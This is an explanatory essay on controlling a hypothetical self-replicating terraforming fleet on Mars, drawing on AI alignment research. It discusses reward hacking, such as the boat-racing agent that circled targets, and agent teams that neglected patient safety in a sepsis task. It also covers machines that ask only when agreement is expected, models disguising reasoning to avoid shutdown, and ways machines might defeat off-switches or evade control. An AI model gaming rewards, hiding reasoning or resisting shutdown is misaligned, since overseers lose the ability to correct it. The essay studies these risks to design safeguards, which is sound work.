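The NASA team expected remote factories to make many decisions without people. The factories would have to find their own materials and judge from what they found whether to build more copies of themselves. They would work out how much power they needed, build new power stations, repair one another, and decide when a machine was worn out. They would also have to reject false commands, including any from their own members, and notice when a nearby machine was disrupting the rest.

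Decisions about wear are relatively safe to delegate, because engineers can set limits before the seed leaves. Delegating the decision to build more copies is riskier, because a planner that aims to finish quickly has reason to build too many. A unit can recognise disruption only if it has some information about what the fleet is supposed to be doing.

### What Mars rovers decide for themselves

Engineers already leave some decisions to rovers on Mars. For most of the past 28 years, human drivers planned each rover's route as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rovers. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, steered themselves for about 5 per cent of the distance they covered. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has steered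 itself for about 90 per cent of a record 45 kilometres, according to Gough's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026).

Perseverance also schedules much of its own day. Until October 2023 it carried out each activity at a time people had set in advance. It now uses planning software that responds to current conditions and to how long each activity really takes, as Chien, Francis and Gaines explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026). The software revises the schedule an average of 16 times a day, according to Chien's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026), and has raised the rover's scientific output by more than 10 per cent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). If every unit in the Mars fleet sent 16 scheduling decisions a day to Earth, controllers would receive more than three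 million a second.

The rover has this freedom only within limits people set. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) describes how engineers plan each day's work and mark areas the rover must stay inside or avoid. The driving software then examines the ground up to 15 metres ahead and picks a path. About a year into the mission, NASA noted that the software avoided rocks and steep slopes very well but did not detect sand by itself, so people marked the sandy areas.

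In December 2025, JPL had Anthropic's AI model Claude choose the waypoints for two rover drives, of 210 and 246 metres. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Claude was doing the work of human planners on Earth, where people could still reject its plan. The Mars designers could test a general method this way before launch, but they could not check every decision made by 18 billion units.

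Hein and Baxter observe that when today's probes meet something new, they mostly stop and wait for orders, which can cause long delays. On long drives, Perseverance's estimate of its own position could be wrong by up to 35 metres, so it sometimes ended a drive early in case it was near dangerous ground. People on Earth then had to work out where it was, which could take a day or more, according to JPL's *Mars Global Localization Pinpoints Perseverance's Location*. A signal takes at most 44 minutes to go to Mars and back, so nearly all of the wait came from the work on Earth. The same source describes how the rover can now do that work itself by comparing its pictures with images from orbit.

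### Orders that are ambiguous, incomplete or wrong

An order to "make the air breathable" is ambiguous, because breathable air can have many different pressures. Freitas's figure of 150 millibars is at the low end. Water vapour takes up part of the pressure in the lungs, so breathing pure oxygen at 150 millibars would be like breathing at nearly 6,000 metres on Earth, higher than any permanent town. Matching the air at sea level would take about 260 millibars and would lengthen the production phase from 330 years to more than 570.

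The order also does not specify the other gases. Mars already has about 6 millibars of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the usual limit for workplaces, and warming the poles would release more. Pure oxygen makes fires burn much faster, so the designers might want another gas to dilute it.

The order also doesn't specify which land to excavate. The fleet needs more than four tons of oxygen for every square metre of Mars. Even if the furnaces extracted all the oxygen in the soil, the units would have to dig up a layer about six metres deep across the whole planet. Sparing one region would mean digging deeper somewhere else.

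A numerical target still leaves some ambiguity. If the average pressure were 150 millibars, the pressure would be about 240 at the bottom of the Hellas basin and 35 on top of the volcano Olympus Mons. If every unit ran its furnace until its own gauge read 150, those on the summit would still be working long after the lowland units had stopped.

An order can also fail to cover a case. The NASA team's literal-minded bulldozer driver knows which parking lot to enter, but nobody has told him what to do if it is full of cars. The team wanted machines that would do what is good for people even when people had forgotten to specify it, but admitted that people might not always know how to define "good".

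An order that is *clear and wrong* covers the case but produces a result nobody wanted. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded it for scoring points, so it learned to circle a group of targets and never finished the race. A Mars unit that earned credit for every kilogram of oxygen it released could likewise take oxygen out of the air and release it again.

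Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such instructions to contracts. A *complete* contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation, but real contracts almost never do. The people who write them can't foresee everything, covering every case costs too much, and courts can't verify some of the facts. Sometimes the writers leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in specifying an AI system's reward are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

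For a fleet on Mars, the designers would benefit from deliberately leaving part of the order blank. They could wait until the seed had surveyed the planet to choose which land to spare, and send that part of the order at any time in the growth phase.

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply *implied terms*. If a robot's only reward is for carrying boxes across a room, it will knock over a vase in its path. A person with an equally short contract will walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building machines that can consult human rules and customs, as the person does. They don't think designers could instead write all of a community's values into the machine, because the right choice might be different if the boxes held urgent medical supplies or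 the vase were sacred.

The Mars fleet would have no courts or neighbours to consult, and customs on Earth would change during the project. An order from the 1670s would have carried implied terms about slavery that few people would want a machine to follow today. To fill gaps in their orders as people would, the units would need regular news from Earth. The designers would also have to decide whether the units should follow the customs of the time when they were designed or of the time when they act.

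### Microbes, corridors and farmland

When an order fails, a unit can follow the order's exact words, try to infer what the designers intended, or stop and ask. None of these works best in every case.

| Case | Follow the words | Infer the intention | Stop and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit finds native microbes | The fleet goes on making oxygen and may kill them | The designers may have disagreed among themselves | False alarms could keep stopping the fleet |
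| Two units' orders conflict | Each undoes the other's work | Both may give way, or neither | Controllers receive millions of small disputes |
| The cheapest method ruins farmland | The fleet uses it | A unit may choose a slower method | One answer serves the whole fleet |

Native microbes would probably have evolved without free oxygen, which is poisonous to many such organisms on Earth. The designers' intentions might not help a unit decide whether to terraform a planet where it finds them. Hein and Baxter describe an advanced "Philosopher" probe that would explore within limits such as planetary protection (not contaminating other worlds), but they list no such limit for their "Founder" probe, which might terraform a planet. A unit could find support for either choice in human plans, whatever the law required by then.

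A unit that finds possible life could ask humans what to do, but the evidence may be unclear. The former diplomat Michael Michaud raises this problem for interstellar probes in *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences* (2013), since a probe might find something that nobody can classify as living or non-living. The Mars fleet is so large that doubtful reports would be routine. If every unit tested its soil once a year, and the test wrongly found life one time in a million, the fleet would report 18,000 false discoveries a year. If the whole fleet stopped for each one, it would hardly ever work. In the production phase, stopping only the unit that made the discovery would not protect the microbes, because oxygen from the other units would reach them through the air.

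Searching early would be better. When the fleet had only 1,000 units, the same test would give a false alarm about once in a thousand years, and no unit would yet be releasing oxygen. But 1,000 units would cover only about eight square kilometres, so they would have to send rovers to search the rest of the planet.

The second case could arise if one unit has orders to copy itself onto any free ground and its neighbour has orders to keep a transport corridor open. If both follow their orders exactly, one will build in the corridor and the other will clear it again. Inferring the intention behind the orders may not help, because the units have the same description and might reason identically, so both would give way or both would carry on. If one unit in a hundred had such a dispute each year, answering them all would take 15,000 people.

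Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result from economics that suggests a better method. When a contract can't cover everything, control should go to the party whose decisions have more effect on the joint result. Thousands of units may depend on one corridor, so the unit that maintains it should decide. The designers could write this priority into the description and let the unit with the lower serial number win ties.

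In the third case, the easiest way to make oxygen might be to melt the soil and pass a current through it. This would leave a glassy crust and destroy the scarce Martian nitrates that plants need. The fleet can measure its oxygen output every day, but nobody can measure harvests centuries away. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that a strong reward for a measurable task can draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. For example, schools that pay teachers by test results encourage them to teach to the test, and a fixed salary might work better. Similarly, the Mars designers might get better land by not rewarding speed.

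A planner might also avoid the easy method if its goal specified that the air is for people, who will also need to eat. The NASA team suggested that machines could reclaim land after mining it, or photograph the Moon's surface first and restore it afterwards. On Mars, photographs would help the units restore the hills but not the nitrates. Asking first would cause little delay here, because the fleet has the whole growth phase to wait for an answer.

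### When an answer is worth the wait

These cases suggest a simple rule. A unit should ask when

(p − q) × L > C

where p is the chance that it will choose wrongly by itself, q is the chance that it will still choose wrongly after getting an answer, and L is the loss from a wrong choice. C is the cost of asking, which includes both the delay and the time of whoever answers.

Suppose a wrong furnace setting would make a unit lose one day's oxygen output, and asking Earth would lower the chance of a mistake from 15 to 5 per cent. Asking would save, on average, a tenth of a day's output, or 2.4 hours of work. If the unit had to stand idle, it would be worth waiting 44 minutes for a reply, but not the day or more that Perseverance used to wait. If a million later units were going to work the same kind of soil, one unit could ask on behalf of all of them, and even a year of research on Earth might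 be worthwhile.

In the microbe example, suppose the designers would accept a 100-year delay to avoid destroying native life, and asking would lower the chance of that mistake by five percentage points. The fleet should then be willing to stop for up to five years. In less serious cases, a unit can often do other work while it waits. If it can easily undo a choice, it can act first and report afterwards.

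The rule's weakness is that the unit has to estimate p itself. An overconfident unit won't ask for permission when it should, and it may have no reason to doubt an order that is clear but wrong. The designers should therefore list some actions that always require permission, whatever the unit's estimate of p, starting with irreversible ones.

Designers could not tell from the number of questions whether the fleet was asking the right ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a machine's willingness to ask could be evidence that it shares people's goals, because a machine that shares them has less to lose from being corrected. But they point out that a strategic machine could ask often when it expected people to agree with it and stay quiet otherwise.

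People who answer the units' questions would also depend on what the units told them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a distinction between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, the ability to decide in practice. Controllers on Earth would keep formal authority over the fleet, but much of the real authority would pass to the machines because the controllers would see Mars mostly through the units' reports.

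### The factories in "Autofac"

A delegated decision can outlast the reason for it. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), a network of automatic factories supplies the survivors of a world war. Five years after the network began, the survivors want to run the economy themselves, but they have no way of sending the factories "the news that the war is over", as one survivor explains in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote. The factories keep using up the planet's minerals to make goods, even though the survivors want them to stop.

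The factories accept complaints, but only through a checklist of problems their designers had foreseen. When the survivors write in a blank space that their milk is "thoroughly pizzled", a meaningless phrase, the network sends a machine that can talk but can't understand abstract ideas. The survivors fail to persuade it to shut the factories down. The Mars fleet would have the same problem if it accepted only answers to its own questions. People would need a way to give it information that its questions don't cover.

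Each factory in the story stays inside its own territory, but the network as a whole has no limit. Likewise, every Mars unit could obey the limits on its own plot while the fleet did something nobody wanted. For example, settlers living comfortably underground after 200 years might want the digging to stop, but a unit whose only order was to reach 150 millibars would carry on.

Storing the reason with the order would help a planner. If the order were to make air so that people could live outdoors, the planner could check whether people still wanted to. But it should not decide that alone, because it might mistake two weeks of radio silence, while the sun was between it and Earth, for a sign that nobody on Earth cared any longer. A fixed program can't consider reasons, so its designers would have to specify in advance how long the order lasts and who may replace it.

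### Decisions that belong to no unit

Some decisions concern the whole planet, such as whether the average pressure has reached its target or the air is becoming dangerous. Every unit could do its own job correctly and leave these decisions to the others. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility* in people, who are less likely to help in an emergency when they know that others could.

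Teams of AI agents can behave similarly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to 1,000 dollars a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much of one goal to give up for the other. Some agents worked alone. Others worked in teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model.

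With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points.

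In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in that task and a smaller share in the news task. The agents usually kept to their assigned parts, which is often what people want from them. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give everyone a written safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it.

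The Mars designers could appoint lead units in the same way. One lead for every thousand units would make 18 million leads. Another 18,000 units could supervise those leads, with 18 above them and one at the top. This would also shorten the queue of questions, because about 550 people on Earth could answer one question a day from each of the 18,000 supervisors.

But a lead that can change other units' instructions can also spread its own mistakes, and one of the 18,000 would have authority over a million units. The experiments used small teams and only Anthropic's models, so they are weak evidence of how well four levels of supervision would work across a planet.

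## Stopping, limiting and redirecting the fleet

If a mistake spread through the fleet, people on Earth would want a way to stop the machines. In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, Dyson assumed that the programs of self-reproducing machines would "remain always under human control". The NASA team was less confident and listed several ways to limit a population of machines, and later authors added others. Many of these methods rely on equipment that a machine could lose and still be able to copy itself.

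### Counting down the generations

The simplest limit is a *generation counter*, a number that drops by one each time a machine copies itself and is then passed on to the copy. A machine whose counter reaches zero can no longer copy itself. If the seed starts at 34 and every round of copying doubles the fleet, growth stops at 2³⁴ units, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁰, with about 6 per cent of Mars still uncovered.

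*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) describes a counter that limits replication, modelled on the *telomeres* in living cells. Telomeres are stretches of repeated DNA at the ends of human chromosomes, and they contain no genes. A cell can't copy the very end of the strand, so its telomeres get shorter at each division. After about 50 divisions the cell stops dividing, which is called the *Hayflick limit*. Ellery's machine stores its description in magnetic memory with a tail of blank memory cells, and it physically removes one of these before each copying. Designers would choose how many generations they need and set the tail's length to match, as Ellery explained in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*.

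Ellery requires a parent machine to shorten its own telomere-like tail, which acts as a counter, as well as its offspring's. A dividing cell is replaced by two daughters with shorter telomeres, but a parent machine survives copying. If only the offspring's counters fell, the seed and other early units could copy themselves forever. Six years after growth should have stopped, the Mars fleet would then be about 64 times its intended size, if there were enough room.

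The harm from a wrong counter depends on which unit has it. Suppose one counter reads ten too high:

| Unit with the wrong counter | Units it should grow into | Units it grows into |
|---|---|---|
| One in the last generation | 1 | 1,024 |
| One 17 copyings from the seed | 131,072 | 134 million |
| The seed | 17 billion | 18 trillion |

How a unit stores the number also matters. In binary, one wrong digit can turn 0 into 32 and allow 4.3 billion units instead of one, whereas an extra cell in Ellery's tail adds only one to the count.

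A checksum of the seed's description can't protect the counter, because the counter has to change. The designers could instead use a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The seed would carry a secret number, and the function's output would replace that number each time the seed was copied. After 34 steps, the output would match a value that every unit treats as zero. A random error would almost certainly produce a number that never leads to that value, so the unit would not copy itself. But a parent that failed to replace its own number could still keep making copies.

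Cancer cells get past the Hayflick limit by rebuilding their telomeres, and 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours do this with an enzyme called telomerase. A Mars unit might do something similar if its repair routine wrongly classified a shortened tail as damaged and restored it from a neighbour's.

Ellery found another weak point in his design. He wants each machine to build two offspring per generation, which would produce 1.5 million machines in 13 generations instead of 20 or 21. This requires a second counter to track the offspring, and copying could run out of control if that counter jammed. The Mars designers could do without a second counter. It would save them no time, because a unit needs a year to build each copy however the generations are numbered.

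As a last defence, Ellery suggests a stored computer virus that activates if a machine starts a third offspring. It would reset the machine's neural networks so that they only output their own settings and could no longer control anything. But copying doesn't test the virus, so a line of machines could lose it without anyone noticing.

Even counters that work perfectly can't make up for lost units. If one copy in 50 failed, the fleet would stop at about 12 billion units. Once every counter reached zero, no unit could replace one that wore out. Seven spare copyings would cover replacements throughout the production phase, but they would also let the fleet grow to 128 times its intended size.

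### Power cuts, crowding and hunters

The NASA team also proposed a radio signal that could cut the power to one machine, a group or all of them. It expected this to be fairly easy because a factory makes its power in one place rather than in every cell, as an animal does. But in Freitas's plan every unit on Mars has its own solar panels, so the signal can stop a unit only if that unit's receiver and switch work. A unit with a dead receiver can still copy itself. If one receiver in a million were dead, the signal would fail to stop 18,000 units. NASA's Mars estimate put the power stations in orbit, where people could turn them off without relying on receivers or switches in the units.

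Designers could also build units that run only while they keep receiving a permission signal, so that a unit with a broken receiver stops. Freitas and Merkle report a similar safety rule in BattleBots, televised fights between remote-controlled robots, where a robot's motors and weapons must lose power within one second of the signal being lost. On Mars the delay before shutdown would have to be longer than the two weeks when the sun interferes with radio signals from Earth, but even a month's delay would let a growing fleet expand by only 6 per cent. But anyone who jammed the signal, or any government that stopped paying for the transmitter, would halt the whole project.

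The NASA team suggested that machines could stop reproducing when crowded, so a Mars unit would copy itself only if it found free ground beside it. Unlike a counter, this rule would let the fleet replace losses automatically, because units would clear away a dead neighbour and free the ground for a new copy. But the rule would fail if a sensor always reported free ground or if a unit cleared away working neighbours. If settlers dismantled some machines to build a town, the remaining machines might also build new ones in its streets.

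Combining safeguards helps if they fail independently. If one counter in a million and one crowding sensor in a million were faulty, the expected number of units with both faults would be only 0.02. But one mistake in the seed's description could disable both safeguards in every unit.

The NASA team thought people might send predator machines to dismantle a population that was out of control. The predators could target one kind of machine, or take apart any foreign machine they met and keep the parts. The team argued that a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population, provided they destroyed machines much faster than the machines copied themselves.

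That is true only if the hunt starts early. Suppose deviant units double every year, each predator dismantles one a day, and a factory makes 100 predators a year. The predators win if they start when the number of deviants is below

100 × 365 / (ln 2)² ≈ 76,000

A line that began with one unit would pass that number after about 16 years. Predators could multiply faster if they copied themselves, but they might then become a second population to control. The two populations might rise and fall in cycles, as in Forgan's simulation. Ellery gives the length of a cycle as 2π√(τ₁τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the characteristic replication times of the two populations. If both times were one year, the numbers would peak about every six years.

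### Parts and instructions from outside

People could also withhold something that every new machine needs. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, designed two such controls for replicators on the Moon. The first is to supply salt from Earth, since the machines need sodium and chlorine for magnets, plastics and metal refining, and both elements are scarce on the Moon. The second is to supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central mine near the lunar south pole. They point out that withholding salt would not work on Mars.

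A Mars unit would need a part it couldn't find or make, and that is hard to arrange when the unit is a factory that can make almost anything. The best candidate may be a chip containing a secret code. If each chip weighed a milligram, the whole fleet would need only 18 tons of them. Delivering them would be harder. Ellery and Eiben warn that central supply points become bottlenecks as the population grows. In the last year of growth, the suppliers would have to deliver about 285 chips a second to sites all over the planet. Deviant units could also take chips from their neighbours.

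Under *broadcast control*, units hold no full instructions and act only on signals from a central source. Freitas and Merkle describe a system in which one computer keeps the plans and transmits each step to the constructors, which carry it out without storing it. Similarly, the nucleus of a living cell sends out chemical copies of genes, and as many as ten million ribosomes follow them to make proteins. Constructors without plans can be smaller and simpler, and people can quickly switch them to a new product. Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe" because no constructor can work alone.

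Sending every unit the same instructions would take little bandwidth. Broadcasting the NASA seed's 272 billion bits over a year takes about 8,600 bits a second, slower than a 1990s dial-up modem, whether the fleet has one unit or 18 billion. But the units would be working on different ground, and sending separate instructions to each of 18 billion units would take about 150 trillion bits a second. A robot whose drill had just hit a boulder would also wait at least six minutes for advice from Earth.

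As a compromise, each unit could control its own drills and furnaces, while the controllers broadcast the description it needs to build a copy. They would stop the broadcast when the fleet was large enough. This would remove the greatest danger of the production phase, because a unit that missed the order to stop would have no description to copy from. However, the description would fit on an ordinary memory card, so a unit with that much spare storage could record it. To make this harder, the designers could keep storage small and have each unit erase the text as it built.

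Broadcasting also lets a mistake reach the whole fleet at once, whereas an error in one unit's stored instructions starts with that unit. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that local control is more robust and adaptable, but they prefer a single source of instructions because they consider it safer. Controllers could reduce the risk of a fleet-wide error by sending each new instruction to a thousand units before the rest.

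### The case against machines that run free

If supervised factories and broadcast-controlled machines can do the work, there may be no reason to build independent replicators. Freitas and Merkle argue that replicators can stay inside a controlled factory and make simpler, tougher products for use outside it. For example, a medical device that works inside the body doesn't need to copy itself there. Chris Phoenix made a similar case in 2004 with Eric Drexler, who had coined the term "grey goo" for runaway replicators and later regretted it. Foresight's *Self-replicating machines and risk* adds that self-replication is a poor test of whether a machine could get out of control or be misused. A machine that can copy itself only while it receives a broadcast may be safer than an independent one that can't copy itself but accepts commands from anyone.

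These arguments are persuasive for factories on Earth. On Mars, however, the machines have to be made from local soil and help build more machines, because rockets could not deliver even one per cent of the fleet in a reasonable time. Distance also makes close supervision from Earth impractical. Ellery and Eiben considered allowing only central factories to build replicators, but rejected the idea because it would give up most of the benefit of replication.

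Exponential growth doesn't require every unit to be able to copy itself. If only one unit in ten could, those units would reach 1.8 billion in about 31 years, and each would then spend nine years building nine workers that can't copy themselves. Growth would take about 40 years instead of 34, a small delay in a 350-year project. The workers would have furnaces but neither a constructor nor a description, so none could start copying itself by mistake. If only one unit in a hundred could copy itself, growth would take about 126 years.

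The NASA team described a commercial version of this idea, a "mule" factory that lacks some part or program it needs to reproduce. The team expected a black market in kits that would restore this ability. On Mars, a nearby machine that can still reproduce could supply the missing part.

Moving the central computer into orbit around Mars would cut the radio delay to well under a second. The orbiting computer would then have the autonomy that the units had lost. Trusting it would still be risky, but people could inspect and replace one computer much more easily than 18 billion.

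### Machines that nobody can switch off

The NASA team also asked whether engineers could build in an off switch that people could always use and the machine could never get around, and what the simplest machine able to defeat such a switch would be like. It reached no firm conclusion, but it thought such a machine would need several advanced abilities at once and probably could not avoid being turned off if it lacked any one of them.

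This is another reason to keep the Mars units simple. Simplicity isn't a guarantee, though, because the team didn't know whether its list of abilities was complete, and a group of units might have abilities that no single unit had.

People can become so dependent on a fleet that they cannot switch it off, even when the switch works. The team asked whether people could "unplug" all their computers, or the American social security system, without great harm. Similarly, after three centuries, settlers might rely on the fleet to repair their homes and keep their air safe.

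### Successors that accept correction

All these controls restrain a machine from outside. A planner might also have a goal that lets people correct it. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called this property *corrigibility*: the agent accepts correction or shutdown by authorised people and builds successors that accept it too. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their conditions for shutdown. The agent should:

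1. shut down when asked;
2. not stop people from pressing the shutdown button;
3. not press the button itself or cause someone else to;
4. build only successors that also respect shutdown;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The fourth condition matters most for the Mars fleet, because a seed could obey every order it received and still build offspring with no receiver. An order to stop would then reach one machine in 18 billion. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the 2015 paper also called for agents to repair broken safety measures. A Mars unit that did this would fix a broken receiver even though its furnace worked without one.

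*Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the third condition, because an agent might be right to encourage people to stop it if its work would lead to catastrophe. A unit that found native microbes, for example, should be free to recommend stopping the fleet.

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, describes a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. The agent gets a free way to refuse a correction, so it has no reason to spend effort on blocking corrections by other means. Its reward for each action is then what it would expect to achieve if it refused, plus a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

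R(action) = Q(action, refusing) + δ if it accepts

Q is the agent's own prediction of how well its original goal would turn out. Suppose a Mars unit expects these scores:

| What the unit does | Original goal | Corrigible goal |
|---|---|---|
| Makes oxygen and refuses corrections | 100 | 100 |
| Makes oxygen and accepts them | 60 | 100 + δ |
| Disables its receiver first, then makes oxygen | 98 | at most 98 + δ |

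Under the original goal, accepting corrections scores lowest because people might shut the unit down. Under the new goal, accepting corrections scores highest, and the unit otherwise chooses the same work as before. The unit scores each action separately, so it has no reason to protect its goal for the sake of later rewards. In Hudson's experiments, the method produced corrigible behaviour in simple simulated worlds. Describing the goal in a language model's prompt also greatly reduced how often the model disguised its reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down.

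Hudson warns that the method gives an agent no reason not to block a correction if blocking it wouldn't hinder the agent's goals. For example, a unit might settle in a canyon with no radio reception if the soil there was as good as anywhere else. The designers would have to ensure that losing contact always hindered the unit's goals.

To cover successors, Hudson defines a *recursively corrigible* goal as one that is corrigible and gives the agent reason to create only agents whose goals are recursively corrigible. The definition assumes that someone can identify which actions create an agent. Building a complete copy clearly counts, but it is less clear whether programming a furnace controller or teaching a neighbouring unit a new method does. A unit could pass on its work to something just outside the definition.

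Nayebi proves that no single reward can meet all five conditions in every environment if the agent simply maximises its total. The environments in his proof include an off switch, a way to tamper with the reward, and disasters that are rewarded as successes. He therefore uses five separate measures, weighted so that earlier ones always override later ones: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. He extends the result to agents that create other agents, and shows that the chance of a safety violation stays below a limit even if the agents learn the measures imperfectly. For Mars, that limit would have to be extremely low, because even a one-in-a-million chance per unit would mean about 18,000 violations.

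The fourth measure is hard to apply to terraforming, because the project is meant to change a planet irreversibly. If the units always put avoiding irreversible changes ahead of their task, they might never release any oxygen. The designers would have to exempt the changes they wanted, and a mistake in the exemption could allow changes they didn't want.

Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm if nobody stops it. His guarantee that people will benefit therefore assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever they expect it to do more harm than good. On Mars, that overseer would have to stay alert for 350 years. If an attacker has altered an agent, no general method can always determine whether it will ever resist correction, although tests over a limited period are possible.

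Corrigibility looks paradoxical in a very capable machine, which has to accept limits that it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) lists ways this might happen. The machine might value accepting limits, but only if its designers have already given it the right values. Its construction might make escape impossible, though nobody has shown how to do this for such a machine. It might work out for itself that keeping people's trust is worthwhile. Or it might lack the ability to escape, in which case it isn't as capable as the paradox assumes. The last possibility is the most useful for Mars, because a machine can make oxygen without being superintelligent.

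### Whose orders count

Designers of a corrigible fleet must still specify whom it should obey. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authorities, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. It adds that developers, owners, operators and users may all have a claim on the same agent, and their interests can conflict. The authorities over the Mars fleet would also change during its work, which would take so long that a fleet launched when the United States declared independence would still have a century left.

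Any channel that lets people correct the fleet could also be used by a hijacker. Making the fleet's goal unchangeable would stop hijackers from altering it, but also the designers and everyone after them.

Digital signatures restrict which orders the fleet will accept, but someone has to protect the secret number used to make them. If thieves had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing it each year, the chance of theft during the project would be about 30 per cent. The designers could instead divide the authority among nine holders, each with a different secret number, and require five to sign each order. If the holders replaced their numbers every year and the thefts were independent, thieves would have roughly a one-in-eight-trillion chance each year of stealing enough numbers to sign an order. The project could also still issue orders after losing up to four holders. However, a government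 that took control of five holders could issue orders without stealing any numbers.

Stopping and redirecting the fleet could require different numbers of signatures. Early in the project, a mistaken stop only causes a delay, so three key holders might be enough to pause the fleet, while a new goal might need seven. The higher threshold makes hijacking difficult, but it also lets three holders block any change of goal.

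In *Capturing the cosmos*, the physicist Jay Olson thinks the decisive struggle would come before launch. He considers probes that copy themselves from galaxy to galaxy, where whoever programs the first probe controls immense resources but can't change the program later. He argues that people would launch such a project only if they were almost certain of their cause, so it would favour small, secretive groups that expel doubters, and he expects such a group to resemble a religious cult.

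Mars is different because signals can still reach the machines after launch. A Mars project could therefore begin with less certainty and a more open organisation. But it might still set off the kind of race Olson describes, in which slightly faster probes could overtake earlier ones and claim a distant galaxy first. If a rival landed a seed five years after the first group, but its machines copied themselves in nine months instead of a year, its fleet would catch up 20 years after the first landing and end up with about nine-tenths of the planet. The first group would therefore have a reason to prevent anyone else from landing.

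### States, owners and the old landscape

International law limits what a launching group could do. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. A company could not launch the seed and disclaim responsibility for its descendants. But the treaty doesn't specify how a state should supervise billions of machines, or who takes over if the state ceases to exist. Russia took on the Soviet Union's treaty obligations when it broke up, but another state's successor may be less willing or harder to identify.

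The treaty also forbids states from claiming territory on other planets by use or occupation, and it guarantees free access to all areas. A fleet that covered every square metre of Mars would be hard to reconcile with either rule. States must avoid "harmful contamination" when they explore other worlds, but the treaty doesn't define the phrase. Releasing oxygen might not count as contamination if Mars is lifeless, but it would be hard to defend if the planet had microbes that oxygen would kill.

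Ownership is uncertain too. The NASA team imagined one country leasing a replicating factory from another and using its own soil to build offspring. The offspring might belong to the factory's owner, or the country might keep them and pay royalties, and the contracts would become complicated within a few generations. On Mars the soil belongs to no country. Under the treaty, being on another world does not change who owns an object built there, which favours the seed's owner. But the treaty lets states keep jurisdiction over the objects they register and launch, and nobody launched the later units, so lawyers could dispute whether the seed's registration covers a machine 34 generations later.

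Dyson's 1970 lecture suggests another way to protect people who disagree with the project. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he imagines a machine that copies itself from desert rock and produces electricity. Lawmakers let it multiply on condition that each machine stores a record of the original landscape at its site and restores it if the site is ever abandoned.

The record would take up little memory. A Mars unit could store the height of its ground at every square centimetre, using 16 bits for each height, in about 1.3 billion bits, less than half a per cent of the memory in NASA's seed. It should also give its neighbours a copy in case it broke down. Someone would have to decide when a site counted as abandoned, because a unit that decided for itself might bulldoze a town whose residents had left during a dust storm.

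Dyson's condition covers only the landscape's appearance. To restore Mars fully, the machines would also have to put 6 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of oxygen back into the rock. If the designers' successors ordered this before anyone lived in the open air, they would lose only the work already done. Once people were breathing the oxygen, removing it would suffocate them, so by then the order should require some signatures from people on Mars.
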